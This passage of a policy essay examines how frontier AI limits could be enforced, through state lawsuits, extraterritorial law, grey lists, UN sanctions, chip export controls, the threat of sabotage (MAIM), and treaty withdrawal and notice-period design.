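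The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and an order to change how OpenAI operates. That order could do more for safety than the penalties, because it could require better isolation and monitoring during tests. But a judge with no special knowledge of AI would have to decide what counts as adequate isolation, and would do so only after the harm and only for one company.

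Other states have also turned to general law. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, Boone reports, and Florida's case rests on consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Developers can't avoid these laws by staying under a compute threshold. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. General laws might survive such an override, depending on whether Congress applied it only to laws written for AI or to any state law applied to AI.

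### How far one country's law can reach

A regulator can control a foreign company if the company wants to sell in the regulator's market. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume its laws don't apply outside California.

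EU rules can influence companies far beyond Europe. If a company must meet a strict rule in a large market and finds it costly to make two versions of a product, it may follow the rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". AI developers can sometimes avoid it by not releasing their models in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release, a European company that builds the model into a product there takes on the developer's duties. This partly closes the loophole, but a small software company doesn't have the information to report on how the model was trained.

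Fines are hard to collect from a company with no offices or assets in the country that imposes them. France's privacy regulator fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. Fines would be similarly hard to collect from a Chinese developer that gave away its model weights and earned nothing in Europe. Regulators who rely on market access have even less power over a model that a company uses only internally, since there is no sale to block.

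### When a government doesn't police its companies

Under a treaty, the other members would hold a government responsible for failing to enforce the rules. They would first need to find out whether it was unable or unwilling to enforce them, because the right response depends on the cause. They could offer money and training if the regulator had only six staff, but if the government was protecting its national champion, they would have to give it a reason to stop.

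Public listing can give countries a reason to comply with international norms. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" while they fix agreed problems. Listing carries no automatic penalties, but banks and investors become more cautious. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan passed a series of laws before it came off the list in 2022.

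An AI grey list could work in the same way on a country that wants to attract data centres or sell AI services. It would put much less pressure on the United States or China, because few customers could do without both. A more likely problem is that one of them changes its own laws. If the United States had promised that its developers would test their models, and Congress then overrode the state laws requiring those tests without replacing them, the country would be breaking its promise even though no company had broken the law.

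### Punishing a state

Members can refuse to trade with a state that breaks an agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging gases with countries outside it, which gave governments a commercial reason to join. A ban aimed at the regulated product is easier to defend than general tariffs, but it would hurt members' own companies if they relied on the banned state's AI models. Trade rules might allow such a ban on security grounds, although the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which could settle the matter, has not functioned since 2019.

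Members could also refer the case to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Such an order requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain on proposals for a peaceful settlement, but it can veto sanctions against itself.

The UN Security Council imposed increasingly strict sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. After relations among the permanent members worsened, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. The Council might act against a small country hosting a secret training run if no permanent member protected it. It couldn't punish the United States or China, which build most frontier models, because each can veto its resolutions.

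### Chips as leverage

Cutting off chips can hurt even a large country. On 19 November 2026, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

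Such controls could support an agreement. They make racing less attractive to China, give Washington something to offer in return for restraint, and may lengthen the American lead enough for American companies to slow down safely. Cloud companies would also have to learn who was using their chips, which inspectors would need to know anyway.

Export controls on chips give a country a reason to comply with an agreement only if complying improves its chance of getting chips. Suppose chip access is worth 10 to China. If China had a 90% chance of access when it kept an agreement and a 10% chance when it broke one, the expected gain from complying would be 8. If the chance were 10% either way, the expected gain would be zero, no matter how severe the shortage was.

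The November rule is closer to the second case, because Washington has not publicly tied it to any Chinese promise on AI safety. It may also convince Beijing that the United States calls for restraint in order to stay ahead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the fragile improvement in relations. Over time, the controls give China more reason to make its own chips.

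Governments can use controls as bargaining chips even if they didn't adopt them for that purpose. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. That deal was about trade, but it suggests that Washington could relax the new rule in exchange for verified limits. Since the rule works through licences, Washington could approve data centres that accept monitoring. Until it makes such an offer, the rule slows a rival without enforcing any limits.

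### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then cyberattacks and perhaps attacks on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation of the leading powers. The argument needs five premises:

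1. A state would see a rival's runaway lead in AI as a threat to its survival.
2. It would notice the attempt in time.
3. It could do enough damage to stop it.
4. It would attack despite the risk of retaliation.
5. The rival, expecting this, would hold back.

The fear is plausible because, as Hendrycks and his co-authors point out, a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Still, neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly named a training run as a reason to attack.

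Noticing in time is harder, because satellites can't see whether researchers have discovered a much better algorithm. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack because of an imaginary one. Spies inside companies would help, but their reports could be wrong too.

Sabotage has usually delayed programmes rather than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009–10, and Iran replaced them within months. AI projects may recover even faster, since a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and move to another cluster. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND have questioned whether attacks could reliably stop work that is spread across many sites. Repeated attacks might stop it, but each would increase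 the risk of war.

A state may also decide that enforcement is too risky. In 1963–64 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test, but President Johnson decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would be far riskier, although an anonymous cyberattack would be easier to order than an air strike.

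The prospect of attack might make the leader hide its work rather than stop it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began the secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered a decade later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the bombing had made Iraq determined to pursue a nuclear programme that had been drifting.

A frightened government might plausibly try sabotage, but it is too unreliable to be the main way of enforcing an agreement. Supporters can argue that fear of mistaken attacks would encourage rivals to accept inspections, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do recommend more transparency. But an attacker could also use a list of declared data centres to choose targets.

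### How an agreement should end

A state can also leave lawfully. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examines how a cap on training compute should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have joined and that the main consequence of breaking it is a damaged reputation. He reviewed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early, and none defined when the problem would be solved and the treaty could end. The table gives the terms of six such treaties.

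| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea in 2003, though many states dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | United States in 2002 |
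| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year | No | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Yes | Nobody |

If a treaty requires a state to give reasons for withdrawing, the state usually has to name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, and it judges for itself whether they do. If a treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties usually forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it, all of them consent, or circumstances have changed fundamentally. But a state that can't leave may refuse to join, or may remain a party and violate the treaty.

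Finke compares ways of deciding when to end the limits by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can check them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to check, but it ignores whether AI has become safer and lets developers prepare to speed up their work on the day the limits end. Waiting for a year without serious AI incidents is open to manipulation, because someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

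He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would give researchers time to work out what "safe enough" means. But an extension also needs agreement, so a state that wanted the limits to lapse could refuse every proposal.

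### Notice periods and the time needed to restart

Finke would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12 months. Four months' notice would let members resume training before the outsider overtook them. This would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would not allow withdrawal.

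A member that leaves with its chips already running poses a different danger. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. Suppose a member with 100,000 of these chips gives 120 days' notice, obeys the rules until the notice ends, then starts training. It finishes on day 149. A rival with the same number of chips that gives notice a week later finishes on day 156, only a week behind, so the notice period has worked. A rival that first needs 12 months to build a data centre finishes on day 394, about eight months behind.

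If the departing member starts training as soon as it gives notice, the period offers little protection:

| H100 chips available | Time to finish the run | Notice still left |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 100 days | 20 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 91 days |
| 290,000 | 10 days | 110 days |

Better algorithms shorten these times further. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold a year, after two years the smallest of these clusters could reach the same ability in about three days. A cap would probably slow that progress, because researchers need compute for experiments, but algorithms would still improve, so a member could break out of an agreement faster the longer it lasted.

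North Korea has shown how a state can use up a notice period in advance. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the announcement one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day before leaving. Other countries still had more than three years to respond before it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, but they might have only weeks after a state withdraws from an AI agreement.

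A longer notice period would not be enough by itself. If an outsider could build a data centre in four months, a year's notice would keep honest members bound for too long, and it would not restrain a member that was willing to cheat. Inspections should therefore continue until the last day of the notice period, and any new notice should restart that period. The agreement could also release every member on the same date once one gives notice, so that none gains a head start by leaving first.

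A stronger safeguard would be to make restarting slow. Members could each hold a digital key to the others' large clusters, so that no country could use its chips for a big training run alone. Finke mentions such proposals but doesn't assume that they will work. A government would have to let its rival switch off computers that its own hospitals and banks may also use. Members could instead dismantle the largest clusters. This would make a quick exit impossible, but members would lose the clusters' civilian benefits from the first day.
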